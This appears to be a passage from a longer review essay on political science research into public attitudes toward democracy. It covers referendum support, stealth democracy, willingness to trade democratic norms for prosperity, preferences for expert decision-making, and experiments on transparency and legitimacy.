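A Dutch panel survey of roughly a thousand people in each of 2017, 2019 and 2020 suggests that many people's views about referendums last. About 70% of the variation in support for referendums came from lasting differences between people, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.7 between two answers from the same person. The other 30% came from people giving different answers in different years, either because they changed their minds or because they answered carelessly. Support for letting an elected parliament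 decide, the system the Dutch already had, was less stable, with only 43% of the variation coming from lasting differences.

Werner's Dutch survey from the same period found that most people supported referendums on some issues and opposed them on others. The two findings are compatible because the panel asked about referendums in general. An apartment owner can say every year that the owners should vote more often while always objecting to a vote on the plants on her balcony.

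The trend in support still depended on how the question was worded. Between 2017 and the later rounds, average support rose for deciding as many questions as possible by referendum but fell for using referendums on some important decisions.

In the Dutch panel, people who distrusted parliament, the government and the parties throughout the three years were much more favourable to referendums than people who trusted them. When one person's trust fell, their support for referendums rose, but only by about a sixth as much as an equal difference in trust between two people would predict. Support for referendums therefore seems to reflect a settled outlook more than a passing mood. It could still be instrumental. If Hibbing and Theiss-Morse are right that people want popular power as a check on selfish politicians, someone who has distrusted politicians for years would have a steady reason to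 want referendums, and would lose interest in them if that distrust ended.

Researchers have studied stability more closely for populist attitudes, which overlap with preferences about process. Schimpf, Wuttke and Schoen (2023) measured three of them in a German panel: hostility to elites, the belief that the people should rule, and the belief that the people are all of one mind. Between August 2017 and March 2021 the average hardly changed, but 67% of individuals moved at least once between agreeing, disagreeing and being neutral. People had many chances to move over the six survey rounds. The comparable figure was 39% for interest in politics and 85% for opinions about the economy.

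In the German data, people's first-round scores correlated at 0.71 with their scores a few months later and at 0.59 with their scores three and a half years later. Converse had found no such decline in his American data, which suggested that people were answering at random, but the German decline suggests that some people really were changing their minds. Schimpf and colleagues place populist attitudes about midway between a fixed trait and a passing state. According to PsyPost, Theuwis similarly found that populist attitudes in Britain and the Netherlands changed more than ideology but less than satisfaction with the government.

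Nobody appears to have published comparable figures for the four stealth items. Werner included them in her survey but questioned people only once. This gap is serious because the claim that people have clear preferences about process depends heavily on these items. Without a panel, we can't tell how many people who say that officials should stop talking and take action would say so again a year later. The evidence on referendums and populist attitudes makes it unlikely that all the answers are random, but it doesn't show how stable the answers to such vague statements are.

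### Whether a stable view is a principled one

If people's answers to the stealth items proved stable in a panel study, many political scientists would take this as a sign that the answers rested on deeper values. Dias (2025), in *Are Principled Opinions More Likely to Stick?*, points out that almost nobody had tested this assumption. He tested it for opinions about policy, using a German panel of about 21,000 people from 2017 to 2021 and a Dutch panel of about 1,300 from 2013 to 2023.

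Dias called an opinion principled if it fitted one of two basic values: concern for other people's welfare, or concern for security, order and tradition. For example, wanting the Netherlands to make it easier to get asylum would be a principled opinion for someone who cares a lot about people unlike themselves. He then checked whether people were still on the same side of the issue in the next round.

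Principled opinions were somewhat more stable. In the Dutch panel, 84% stayed on the same side, compared with 71% of opinions that clashed with the person's values. But agreeing with one's party made a much bigger difference, as the German results show.

| Comparison in the German panel | Extra chance of staying on the same side |
|---|---|
| Opinion fits the person's values, among people who disagree with their party | 6.6 points |
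| Opinion fits the person's values, among people who agree with their party | 2.3 points |
| Opinion matches the person's party, among opinions that clash with their values | 25.8 points |
| Opinion matches the person's party, among opinions that fit their values | 21.5 points |

An opinion that matched the position of someone's party but contradicted their values was much more likely to last than one that matched their values but contradicted their party's position. Dias thinks people mostly imitate their parties. His data can't quite show this, because he defined a party's position as the majority view of its members. People may agree with other members because they live among them, or because they share values that the surveys did not measure. But the results do show that an opinion's stability alone is poor evidence that it rests on principle.

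Dias did not study opinions about procedure, but his argument may well apply to referendums, on which parties have taken sides. In the Dutch panel from 2017 to 2020, supporters of the radical right supported referendums especially strongly. In Germany, the gap in average support between voters of the radical-right Alternative for Germany and voters of the Greens grew from 0.4 points in July 2013 to 1.6 in September 2017. Some people on each side probably have steady views about referendums mainly because their party does.

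Dias also argues that a principled opinion sometimes ought to change. A German who cares about security may support higher defence spending, but reasonably stop supporting it once the country has spent a great deal, or if Russia responds by building up its own forces. The person still has the same values, but they justify a different policy in the new circumstances.

People can turn against a procedure because of its result, but for a reason they held all along. An apartment owner who believes that nobody should be priced out of her building may support owners' votes for years, then want limits on them when a majority approves a marble lobby that two pensioners can't afford. To tell this apart from ordinary disappointment, we would need to know whether she would want the same limits on a vote that went her way. In the German panel, people who welcomed the Brexit result showed no sign of wanting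 fewer referendums.

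## Whether agreement on democratic rules holds in particular cases and at a cost

People who support a rule in general often want exceptions to it. Nearly all the owners in a block of flats may agree that every owner should have an equal say, yet most may also think that an owner who hasn't paid the service charge shouldn't vote on the roof. They give up nothing by supporting the general rule, but the particular case involves a neighbour they resent or a bill they will have to pay.

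### Agreement on principles, disagreement on cases

In the 1950s, many political theorists assumed that a democracy can't survive unless nearly everyone agrees on its basic principles. Prothro and Grigg (1960), in *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*, checked whether Americans did agree by interviewing a random 1% of the registered voters in two university cities, Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. The sample was better educated than most Americans and left out people who had never registered, so agreement should have been easier to find than in the country as a whole.

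The interviewers asked whether people agreed that democracy is the best form of government, that majority vote should decide who holds public office, and that every citizen should have an equal chance to influence policy. They also asked whether a minority should be free to criticise the majority's decisions and to try to win the majority over. Between 94.7% and 98.0% agreed with each of the five principles. Ten other statements applied the principles to particular cases.

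| Statement, in shortened form | Answer that fits the principles | Where most people gave the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Only well-informed people should vote in a city referendum | Disagree | Tallahassee |
| Only taxpayers should vote in a city referendum on tax-funded projects | Disagree | Both cities |
| If a Black person legally wins election as mayor, white people should not let him take office | Disagree | Neither |
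| If a Communist legally wins election as mayor, people should not let him take office | Disagree | Both cities |
| A doctors' association has a right to get doctors to vote as a bloc | Agree | Both cities |
| The city should allow a speech against churches and religion | Agree | Neither |
| The city should allow a speech in favour of government ownership of railways and big industries | Agree | Neither |
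| The city should allow a Communist to speak in favour of communism | Agree | Tallahassee |
| The city should not allow a Black person to run for mayor | Disagree | Neither |
| The city should not allow a Communist to run for mayor | Disagree | Both cities |

Agreement did not reach 90% on any of the ten statements in either Ann Arbor or Tallahassee. On six of them, opinion in both cities was closer to an even split than to unanimity. Highly educated voters gave the most democratic answers to every statement, but 75.8% of them in Ann Arbor and 81.5% in Tallahassee wanted only taxpayers to vote on tax-funded projects. Nearly everyone in the survey supported an equal chance to influence policy, so at least roughly seven in ten of these educated voters must have endorsed both that principle and the taxpayer restriction.

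Some of the answers contradict the principles less plainly than Prothro and Grigg thought. Limiting the vote to taxpayers comes closest to a plain contradiction, because people who pay no tax are citizens too, and the principle is that every citizen should have an equal chance to influence policy. But someone might appeal to the same principle in objecting to doctors voting as a bloc, because it would give doctors more influence than other citizens. Someone who would keep an elected Communist out of office might believe that Communists would abolish elections. It is much harder to find a democratic reason for barring a Black candidate, as 42.0% of the Tallahassee voters wanted to do.

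Prothro and Grigg suggest that people who would silence a Communist are reacting to communism and have nothing against free speech. If so, they hold the principle but care more about opposing communism. Other people may not have noticed what the principle implies. Highly educated voters were the most likely to reject limiting the vote to well-informed people, although the limit would have affected them least. Self-interest would have made them the least likely to reject it, so education probably helped them see what the principle implied. Converse explained similar inconsistencies in the same way.

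### Whether a democracy needs its citizens to agree

Prothro and Grigg assumed that the United States was a democracy, and concluded that a democracy can exist without agreement on cases like these. They thought apathy helped, because many people with undemocratic opinions never act on them. A few months before the survey, a Black candidate had run for mayor of Tallahassee, and white residents had made no effort to obstruct the campaign. Prothro and Grigg added that people might have acted on their opinions if local leaders had encouraged them to, as happened in the crisis over desegregating schools in Little Rock, Arkansas.

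The political scientist Herbert McClosky welcomed this challenge to an assumption that went back to Tocqueville. His *Consensus and Ideology in American Politics* (1964) took up Robert Dahl's suggestion that a stable democracy needs people to accept its procedures, but not to believe they are better than the alternatives. Dahl also expected more agreement on democratic norms among people active in politics than among voters in general.

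McClosky compared the politically influential with the general public using 1950s surveys of several thousand people. Both groups overwhelmingly supported the abstract principles but supported specific applications much less, according to *The original democracy scale and its re-application*, a set of lecture slides about his research. The politically influential widely accepted the rules of the game, but agreement among the general public fell short of 75%. So a democracy can apparently function without mass consensus if the people who run it follow the rules and everyone else goes along.

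The American case is weak evidence that democracy can survive without consensus on its rules, because the system that survived denied some people the rights in question. Southern states in the 1950s kept many Black citizens from voting. Prothro and Grigg thought it fortunate that the people with the least democratic opinions were also the least likely to act. *Elites, Participation, and the Democratic Creed* criticises research of this kind for "essentially conservative premises and implications".

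Dahl's idea also gives little reason to hope that agreement on procedure will reconcile people to losing. Someone who has gone along with a rule out of habit may have no reason to defend it when a leader they trust attacks it.

### What people give up for prosperity

Recent experiments test whether people support democratic principles when doing so means giving up something else they want. Most use the conjoint format that Clayton and colleagues examined, in which features vary randomly. In August 2024, for *Benefit Seekers or Principle Holders?*, Mortenson and Nisbet (2025) showed 623 Americans five pairs of imaginary countries and asked which country in each pair was closer to their ideal democracy.

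The countries differed in political equality, the rule of law, freedom of expression and the economy. Each feature had three versions, which treated everyone well, favoured people like the respondent, or disadvantaged them. For the economy, this meant that everyone had what they needed, or that people like the respondent were either wealthy or poor. On average, respondents most liked the version that treated everyone well and least liked the one that disadvantaged people like them.

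Mortenson and Nisbet conclude that many Americans will trade democratic principles for material benefits. When everyone in a country had what they needed, respondents chose it more than half the time, whether or not its laws treated people equally. When people like them were poor, they chose even countries with equal treatment less than 55% of the time. But this pattern alone doesn't show that equal treatment mattered less to them. Suppose that people had chosen countries at these rates:

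| | Everyone has what they need | People like you are poor |
|---|---|---|
| Law treats everyone equally | 70% | 50% |
| Law treats people unequally | 50% | 30% |

In this invented example, poverty makes a country with equal treatment 20 points less popular, but equal treatment adds 20 points in both columns. People value it equally in both cases and also dislike being poor. Unlike in the example, Mortenson and Nisbet found that the value people placed on each right varied with the economy. But they acknowledge that they can't tell statistically whether the economy changed how people saw the rights or the rights changed how people saw the economy.

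After the experiment, respondents ranked nine features of democracy by importance. These rankings mostly failed to predict which countries they had chosen, except that the quarter of respondents who gave most weight to civil liberties preferred a country where everyone had enough to one where people like them were wealthy. The rankings were fairly unreliable measures, so they might have predicted little even if people's beliefs had guided their choices. Nisbet argues in an article from Northwestern University (2026) that Americans overwhelmingly say they support democracy, but that such answers often don't predict what they do.

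Nisbet also thinks the experiment helps explain why Democrats gained so little in 2024 from warning that democracy was on the ballot. An exit poll that he and Mortenson cite suggests another explanation, because voters who thought democracy was under threat favoured Donald Trump by 52% to 47%. Many of them presumably saw the Democrats as the threat, in which case they weren't knowingly giving up democracy for cheaper groceries.

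### Elections count for more than checks on leaders

A much larger experiment shows more clearly which norms people hold on to. In *Elections Without Constraints?*, Neundorf, Dahlum and colleagues (2026) asked 35,281 people in 32 countries, half of them autocracies, which of two imaginary countries they would rather live in. They recruited people through Facebook and Instagram ads, so some samples had too many educated and politically interested people.

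People chose countries with free and fair elections about 58% of the time and countries without them about 42% of the time, a difference of 16 percentage points. A prosperous economy made people 15 points more likely to choose a country. Free speech mattered slightly less than prosperity, and limits on political leaders' power mattered much less. Any one of these political features usually mattered less than prosperity, but two together typically added about 25 points.

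Some of these results are hard to reconcile with Mortenson and Nisbet's account. People who were struggling on their income did not favor the economy over democracy any more than people who lived comfortably did. People who agreed that democracy is the best form of government reacted more strongly to the political features, especially elections, so their stated views on democracy helped predict their choices.

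Other researchers have also found that people are reluctant to give up elections. Adserà, Arenas and Boix ran an experiment in the United States, France and Brazil in which an overwhelming majority valued democratic institutions above everything else. Their later paper, *The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World* (2026), uses a conjoint experiment in eight countries to study how people value political and economic goods. Neundorf and colleagues also cite a six-country experiment in which people rarely gave up elections except for physical safety, and another experiment in which people gave up media freedom and independent courts more easily than elections.

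Neundorf and colleagues found no clear effect of crime on people's choices, which seems to conflict with the finding about safety. They suggest that their description of crime as a continuing social problem was less alarming than a direct threat to the respondent.

People may also give up checks on leaders without thinking they are sacrificing democracy. When Neundorf and colleagues asked people how democratic imaginary countries were, elections and free speech affected the answers considerably more than limits on leaders did. A voter could therefore be firmly committed to democracy, as they understand it, and still support a president who ignores the courts. This is a serious weakness in public agreement on democratic rules, because elected leaders who want to stay in power often begin by weakening the institutions that could stop them.

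### Rights that people would suspend in a pandemic

Even elections had little influence on people's choices in an experiment about emergencies. In November 2021, during a wave of Covid-19, researchers surveyed 9,000 people in Germany, Hungary, Japan, Poland, South Korea and Spain. They asked respondents to imagine a future disease that would kill about one person in a hundred if the government did nothing, and then to choose between packages of measures that would initially last two months.

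| Measure in the package | Effect on the chance of choosing it |
|---|---|
| Ban on leaving home without a special reason | Down 8.5 points |
| Closure of shops and services beyond basic supply | Down 7.9 points |
| Ban on private gatherings with other households | Down 4.4 points |
| Closure of schools and childcare | Down 2.3 points |
| Postponement of elections | No clear effect |
| Ban on political rallies and demonstrations | No clear effect |
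| Fines for news media that publish false information | No clear effect |
| Duty on employers to let people work from home, at least part of the time | Up 6.4 points |

The researchers had predicted that people would defend their political rights, and they interpret the result as relative indifference. It suggests that people cared more about going out than about voting on time. But a ban on leaving home affects almost everyone every day, while a two-month delay to an election may affect nobody if no election is due. Postponing an election is also a much smaller loss than living in a country without free elections, which Neundorf and colleagues asked people to consider.

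An average effect near zero can also hide strong opinions, since strong objections from half the public would cancel out strong approval from the other half. Countries split in a similar way. Postponing elections cut support by 7.1 points in Hungary, while people in Poland and Japan slightly preferred packages that included it.

In a second experiment, the same people compared seven ways for a government to reach decisions on major challenges. They rated consulting experts as the most important and holding a vote in parliament as the least important. The option described experts as advising the government, not making its decisions, so the rating doesn't necessarily show support for rule by experts. Most of the Andalusians who had to choose a role for experts also wanted them to advise rather than decide.

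### Whether a norm with a price has any value

A person can value a norm and still give it up for a large enough benefit. The size of the benefit needed indicates how much they value the norm, and by that measure commitment to elections looks considerable. In the 32-country experiment, free elections affected people's choices about as much as the difference between a prosperous country and one in economic hardship, a difference most people would consider very large. Limits on leaders affected their choices far less, and in the pandemic experiment a short delay to an election reduced support for a government only slightly on average.

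These estimates of what people would give up are rough. Nobody in the experiments actually became poorer or lost a vote, and random answers can distort the results, as Clayton and her colleagues showed. People's reasons for their choices are also uncertain. Neundorf and colleagues point out that some people may have preferred countries with free elections because they expected those countries to be better run. Their support would then be instrumental, like much of the support for referendums.

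### A darker reading of the stealth answers

People may also break democratic norms because they want their own side to win. The political scientists Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik found that both Republicans and Democrats were willing to vote for politicians of their own party who would prosecute journalists or ban protests by their rivals. Neundorf and colleagues caution that such experiments may overstate people's tolerance of authoritarian rule, because voters may doubt that a candidate would carry out these threats or that the courts would allow it.

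*Are Stealth Democrats Really Committed to Democracy?* applies this suspicion to people who want government without debate or compromise. Its 2018 survey of 1,500 Americans used three of the four stealth items, leaving out the one about business people because respondents might have answered it with President Trump in mind. Nearly a quarter strongly agreed with all three. The researchers then tested three possible reasons for wanting this kind of government.

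To measure discomfort with disagreement, it asked whether people felt uneasy when others argued about politics. It measured authoritarian attitudes by asking which qualities matter more in a child, such as obedience or self-reliance. It measured support for protective leaders with five statements that leaders had to crack down on people who undermined American values, use rough language about groups that refused to work hard, attack their rivals' reputations, shut down hostile news organisations and bend the rules for "people like you".

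| Possible reason | Difference in stealth score between people lowest and highest on this measure |
|---|---|
| Discomfort with political disagreement | 0.08 |
| Authoritarian attitudes | 0.06 |
| Support for protective leaders | 0.38 |

The stealth score runs from 0 to 1, so the estimate for openness to protective leaders is large. The estimates for the other two reasons became weaker once the researchers accounted for this openness. Discomfort with disagreement went with higher stealth scores only among people open to protective leaders. This counts against Hibbing and Theiss-Morse's view that many people want politics out of sight simply because they find conflict unpleasant.

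The comparison between the three reasons is not entirely fair, though. Agreeing with a statement raised a person's score on both the stealth items and the protective leader scale, so a tendency to agree with statements whatever they say (acquiescence bias) could make the two look more closely related than they are. The questions about children avoid this problem because they made people choose between two good qualities. Discomfort was measured with a single question, which is cruder than a scale of five statements, so the true connection between discomfort and stealth attitudes may be stronger than 0.08.

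Some of the statements also overlap. A person who thinks officials should "stop talking and just take action" could easily agree that leaders must sometimes bend the rules "to get things done". The researchers tried a shorter scale, with only the statements about attacking rivals and bending the rules, and still found a difference of 0.28. This rules out the references to American values as the main explanation, but the shorter scale still includes the statement about bending the rules, which has the clearest overlap.

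### Authoritarians, or people who expect everyone to agree

Muhlberger puts more weight on authoritarianism. He expected authoritarians to dislike political debate because it implies that leaders should have to give reasons, while authoritarians think people should simply obey. His main evidence comes from 568 Pittsburgh residents who spent a day at a university discussing or thinking about local policy. Researchers recruited them by calling random phone numbers and offering a four-in-five chance of a free computer. Only 22% of the people they reached agreed to take part, and 37% of those turned up.

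Muhlberger measured most attitudes on seven-point scales. With other factors held constant, a one-point difference on each scale went with the following differences in stealth attitudes:

| Attitude | Difference in stealth attitudes |
|---|---|
| Sense of duty to put family or group before oneself | 0.20 |
| Belief that most Americans share one's political priorities | 0.17 |
| Respect for traditional authority and wish to punish people who defy it | 0.16 |
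| Dislike of political conflict | 0.05, not statistically clear |
| Belief that some social groups should dominate others | 0.03, not statistically clear |

Like the 2018 survey, this suggests that dislike of conflict explains stealth attitudes poorly. It also gives some support to the authoritarian reading, but the strongest predictor in the table is a sense of duty to one's family or group, which many people feel without wanting to silence anyone. The belief that most Americans share one's priorities is also central to Hibbing and Theiss-Morse's theory.

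Muhlberger counts this mistaken belief as part of a wider authoritarian outlook, along with a strong need for order, little enjoyment of hard thinking and difficulty seeing other people's political views. When he combined all these traits into one measure, it predicted stealth attitudes much more strongly, with a difference of 0.46 for each point. But the combined measure includes much of the rival explanation, so this result can't show that authoritarianism is the better explanation.

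He also reports that stealth attitudes weakened after people had deliberated. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that people have a deep and lasting wish to avoid politics. It is easier to reconcile with Hibbing and Theiss-Morse's view that people misunderstand why others disagree, because a day spent with strangers who hold different opinions might correct that misunderstanding. The participants had volunteered for a day of political discussion, so the effect could be smaller among people who would never attend.

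Hibbing and Theiss-Morse deny that the people they studied are "authoritarians, preferring political decisions to be made by a detached dictator". Neither survey proves them wrong, because correlations can't show why someone gave an answer. A person may dislike debate because they want a leader who will fight for their side, or they may be so tired of debate that they will put up with a leader who bends the rules, though they would prefer an honest one.

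An experiment could help to separate these motives. All respondents would judge a leader who acts without debate or compromise, and the researchers would vary whether that leader bends the rules for the respondent's side, bends them for the other side or keeps to them. People who want fair government without having to watch it should prefer the leader who keeps to the rules, while people looking for a protector should prefer the one who bends the rules for their side.

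## Whether people prefer decisions made out of sight

People who want an honest leader rather than one who bends the rules for their side may still differ about which parts of politics they want to avoid. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse write that people don't want to make political decisions or give much advice to those who do, and "would rather not know all the details". They add that people dislike watching others argue their way to a decision and would like to hand authority to someone else. They treat these attitudes as one outlook, but a person can hold any of them without the others.

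| Wish | A flat owner with only this wish | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Not to take part | Reads the minutes of every meeting but never attends | People turn down easy invitations from organisers they trust |
| Not to have to watch | Votes on big repairs but never reads the minutes | People accept a decision just as readily when they know little about how it came about |
| Not to see conflict | Likes meetings until somebody raises their voice | People like the same decision less when they learn that it caused a quarrel |
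| To hand decisions to experts | Wants the surveyor to decide, in front of all the owners | People still choose experts when the question spells out what the experts would do |

The evidence on whether people want to take part in politics is mixed. Few Europeans accept invitations to citizens' assemblies, but many Americans agreed to meet their member of Congress. Cucciniello et al. (2017) reviewed research on government transparency and concluded that transparency increases participation, which gives some reason to doubt that people would avoid politics no matter how much it improved. But the increase may come from a few people who were already interested, in which case most people could still prefer not to take part.

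### Handing decisions to experts

About a third of Americans in the 1998 survey thought government would run better if unelected experts made the decisions. VanderMolen (2017), in *Stealth Democracy Revisited*, tested the strength of such views with new questions on the 2014 Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large American survey. People were not strongly attached to the usual forms of democratic participation, as Hibbing and Theiss-Morse would expect. But their support for experts weakened when the questions measured it more precisely and put expert decision making in a present-day context. VanderMolen concludes that these preferences appear shallow.

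The two results are compatible, because someone can be lukewarm about voting on the roof without wanting the surveyor to take over. But if a survey offers experts as the only alternative to politicians, that person may choose them. A vague question also lets everyone imagine an expert they like, and some will find that a more detailed question describes a different one.

So the first answer is a poor guide to what people would accept, but they may still have a view. Among the Finns, too, a change of wording cut support for experts without much changing who supported them most. Some of VanderMolen's respondents may have had a steady view about a particular kind of expert, which only the more precise questions revealed.

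A 2017 experiment in seven European countries was more specific about what the experts would do. The 7,357 participants chose between two ways of handling a single issue, such as climate change, immigration or taxes. Each description named who would design the policy, who would make the final decision and who would carry it out. The table shows how replacing elected politicians with a committee of independent experts at each stage affected people's choices.

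| Stage | Elected politicians in the comparison | Effect across all issues | Effect on climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the policy | The national government | Up 9 points | Up 18 points |
| Making the decision | A vote in parliament | No clear effect | Up 7.5 points |
| Carrying it out | A committee of parliament with members from all parties | Up 9 points | Up 18 points |

People wanted experts to work on the policy before and after the decision, but on most issues they were no keener on experts making the decision than on parliament making it. They showed no preference for parliament either, although the prediction in the study was that they would want their representatives to decide. Deciding by referendum made a process about 5 points more popular than deciding by a vote in parliament.

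The 9-point result for carrying out policy may be too high, because ministries and agencies usually do this work and a committee of party politicians may have struck people as a strange choice. The preference for experts appeared among people with low or medium trust in politics. If people wanted experts only for their knowledge, those who trusted politicians should have wanted them too, so part of the appeal is probably that experts are not politicians.

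Climate change was the only issue on which people preferred experts to make the decision. Its technical nature does not seem to explain this on its own, because the study also classed security and counter-terrorism as technical and found no such effect there at the decision stage.

Consulting experts can also make a decision seem more legitimate. Himmelroos and Setälä asked 1,243 people to judge an imaginary decision by the Finnish parliament about euthanasia. Their judgment of its legitimacy depended most on whether they liked the result, but they also thought it more legitimate if experts or citizens had been involved. The Italians in Vittori and colleagues' experiment rated a parliament that had consulted experts higher than a government of experts. Together, these studies are much stronger evidence that people approve of expert advice than that they approve of expert rule.

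These findings are weak evidence that people want invisible government. The European experiment did not mention whether the committee of experts would meet in public, so people who chose it might have imagined televised hearings. People who favour handing a decision to someone else may well object to having it made out of public view.

### What happens to approval when Congress is busy

If people dislike seeing conflict, they should think less of a legislature when its members quarrel. *Explaining Congressional Approval* (Durr, Gilmour and Wolbrecht, 1997) looked for this pattern in the United States between 1974 and 1993. Polling companies had asked about Congress irregularly and in different words, so the study combined more than 40 questions, asked nearly 300 times in all, into one quarterly measure. Approval fell when members of Congress fought among themselves, overrode the president's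 veto or passed major bills, all of which are part of Congress's job.

The finding about major bills fits poorly with the stealth democracy view. In 1998, 86% of Americans agreed that officials should stop talking and take action, and a major law is about as much action as Congress can take. But people who want action in general may still object when Congress chooses a particular action, because they then have to live with the disruption and help pay for it.

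Ramirez (2009), in *The Dynamics of Partisan Conflict on Congressional Approval*, extended the data to 2000 and found that conflict between the parties had a direct and lasting negative effect on how people viewed Congress. This contradicted the argument of some political scientists that voters should reward parties that offer clear choices and fight for their supporters. He suggests that people use party conflict as a shortcut for judging Congress. Lawmaking is too complicated for most people to follow, but anyone can notice a fight, and many people take it as a sign that members are ignoring the facts.

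Ramirez's result supports the earlier finding but isn't an independent check on it, because about 75% of the calendar quarters it covers were also in the first study. National totals also can't show whether people are reacting to seeing a fight or to what the fight is about. In a year when the parties clash over taxes, some people may think less of Congress because they are worried about their taxes.

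An experiment can avoid that problem by describing the same law to everyone. Curry (2015), in *Public Attitudes toward Congressional Action*, did this on the survey VanderMolen had used. The law was an imaginary transport bill, modelled on a popular 2005 law that passed with support from both parties. One group read only what the bill would do. Another also read that the votes had been close and that Republicans had united against it. A third read that supporters had used a special budget procedure to get round opponents who might have blocked it, and a fourth read about both the conflict and the procedure.

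Across all the groups, 63% approved of the bill. Approval was lower among people who read about the conflict or the procedure than among those who read only about the policy. They may have assumed that the opponents had found something wrong with the bill. But approval fell whichever party people supported, and a Democrat would not normally take Republican opposition as a reason to dislike a law. So at least some people probably disliked the way the law came about.

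Curry's experiment is good evidence that learning about conflict makes people like a decision less, but it doesn't show that they want politicians to hide the conflict. An owner might enjoy her building less after hearing about an argument over the roof, but be far angrier if she learned that the building's committee had hidden it from her.

### When people learn how a decision came about

Jenny de Fine Licht, a political scientist at the University of Gothenburg, and her colleagues have run several experiments on whether people accept decisions more readily when they know more about them. They distinguish between letting people see the discussion and keeping it private but explaining the reasons afterwards. In the example of the flats, the first would mean letting owners sit in on the committee, and the second would mean sending them a letter about why it chose slate.

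*Open Procedures and public legitimacy* (de Fine Licht and Naurin, 2010) describes an experiment with upper secondary school students in Sweden. The students read about a meeting where the head teacher and representatives of students and teachers set rules on mobile phones in class and on formal complaints against teachers. The story had five versions, and after reading, the students judged how fair the procedure was.

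| Could students watch by web camera? | Did they learn the reasons afterwards? | What they read of the discussion | Fairness, compared with a closed meeting with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Nothing | Lower |
| No | Yes | Nothing | (the comparison) |
| Yes | Yes | Nothing | No clear difference |
| Yes | Yes | People exchanging arguments and changing their minds | Higher |
| Yes | Yes | People making demands and threats | No clear difference |

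*Does transparency generate legitimacy?* (De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues, 2011) found that students accepted a decision more readily when they were given reasons for it. Filming the meeting increased acceptance further only if students also read part of the discussion and it was a good one. The paper concludes that decision makers can gain a good deal of acceptance just by explaining themselves carefully after a private meeting. The later journal version, *When does transparency generate legitimacy?*, calls the idea of a simple link between openness and legitimacy naive.

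There was no clear difference in how fair the procedure seemed to students who read about threats and students who read only the reasons. If people find political conflict hard to watch, the students who read about threats should have thought it less fair. The study may have been too small to find a difference, or students who care about their phones may expect people to fight for them. De Fine Licht and Naurin also don't list a significant difference between the cooperative discussion and the bargaining, so the experiment is better evidence that people like good arguments than that they dislike bad ones.

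The second experiment gave nearly the opposite result. Swedish adults read a newspaper article about health authorities that had stopped paying for in vitro fertilisation (IVF) to expand psychiatric care for teenagers. The articles attributed the decision to either doctors or politicians, sometimes after they had consulted a panel of citizens, and presented it in either a good or a bad light. One group instead read only what the authorities had decided, not who had made the decision or how. That group trusted health care institutions the most, even compared with people who read a favourable account of a decision that citizens had helped to make.

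De Fine Licht and Naurin explain this with the idea of a taboo trade-off, from the psychologists Alan Fiske and Philip Tetlock. People find it offensive to weigh some things against each other, such as lives against money, although hospitals with limited budgets have to do it every day. People may tolerate these choices as long as nobody spells them out.

The explanation is plausible but doesn't fit the experiment perfectly. The group that trusted institutions most also knew that money for IVF had gone to teenagers' psychiatric care, but it had no description of the people who moved the money. Perhaps a description makes readers picture someone coldly comparing a childless couple with a depressed teenager. A simpler possibility is that any description gives readers something to object to, because some distrust doctors, others distrust politicians, and others see little point in a citizens'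 panel.

Comparing the two results is also risky, because the experiments differed in what they measured as well as in their subject. The students judged the fairness of a procedure, while the adults reported their trust in institutions. De Fine Licht's doctoral thesis, *Magic Wand or Pandoras Box?* (2014), which draws on five experiments, supports the same conclusion more firmly. It finds that openness can make decisions more or less legitimate, with the negative effect most notable when they concern life and death. Giving people reasons can work as well as, or better than, more demanding kinds of openness. The IBM Center for The Business of Government (2014) describes one of the five experiments, which had over 1,000 participants and found that the effects of openness varied between policy areas.

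This doesn't mean that people like secrecy. The adults who trusted health care most didn't know how the authorities had made their decisions, but nobody had told them that the authorities were withholding this information. A German experiment tested secrecy more directly, after public protests about the closed talks on trade deals between the European Union and North America. According to *Wheeling and dealing behind closed doors*, people supported a policy less when the negotiations behind it had not been transparent. People seem not to miss information they haven't thought about, but they seem to resent learning that it was kept from them.

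### Being able to look, and seldom looking

Stealth democracy allows for this, because it lets people call the government to account when they care enough. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse call this "unobtrusive accountability", which differs from wanting a government that nobody can see. An owner with this outlook would never read the committee's accounts, but would want them kept in the caretaker's office in case she changed her mind.

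If they are right, people should seldom look, object when they lose the chance to look, and accept decisions more readily when they have that chance, even if they don't use it. The evidence is strongest for the objection, and comes from the German experiment and Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen's research on government bodies that publish information online. His *Transparency and trust* describes openness as a "hygiene factor", like clean cutlery in a restaurant. In three experiments, openness didn't raise trust, but trust could fall when people were disappointed by how open the government was. This is the pattern to expect if openness is a safeguard that people take for granted.

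The evidence that an unused chance to look makes people more accepting is weaker. Some public administration researchers have proposed that citizens value being able to get government information even if they never do, which they call latent transparency. The Swedish students read that they could watch the meeting by web camera, and this made no clear difference to them. But every version that offered the camera also gave the reasons for the decisions, so the experiment can't show whether the camera alone would have reassured students.

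De Fine Licht's *Transparency actually* (2014), which reports an experiment with 1,099 participants, suggests that being told a decision was open affects people's acceptance of it more than how open it really was. Participants who thought a decision had been made openly also thought it fairer and were more willing to accept it. Their impression of its openness depended largely on statements from outside sources, and its actual openness had no direct effect on whether they accepted it.

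That is a reasonable way for a busy person to behave, provided that somebody does check. If each of the twenty owners independently has a 5% chance of inspecting the accounts in any year, the chance that at least one of them will is about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). That should worry a committee member who is thinking of taking a commission from the roofer. But each owner has a good reason to leave the job to the other nineteen. If this lowers each owner's chance of checking to 1%, the chance that anyone checks falls to about 18%, and no owner would notice the difference.

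The safeguard also depends on who controls what people can see. De Fine Licht and Naurin report that European Union ministers began taking much longer lunches after television cameras arrived in their meetings, so they could talk in private first. In Sweden, where the law has given the public access to official documents since the eighteenth century, officials learned to settle delicate matters in conversation rather than in writing, and one critic complained that Swedes had the right to examine empty cabinets. A commission investigating the country's secret Cold War dealings with NATO had to go to London for some of the most important papers.

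Information that officials don't control is harder to stage. De Fine Licht and Naurin cite research which found that a free press reduces corruption more effectively than laws requiring governments to publish information. But journalists mostly report bad news, so an effective safeguard may make government less popular. Other research they cite found that in countries with more corruption, greater transparency went with lower trust in institutions. Cucciniello and colleagues' review found that transparency helps to reduce corruption but is less effective at building trust. A fall in approval is therefore a poor reason to withhold information, since it may mean only that people have learned what officials were doing.

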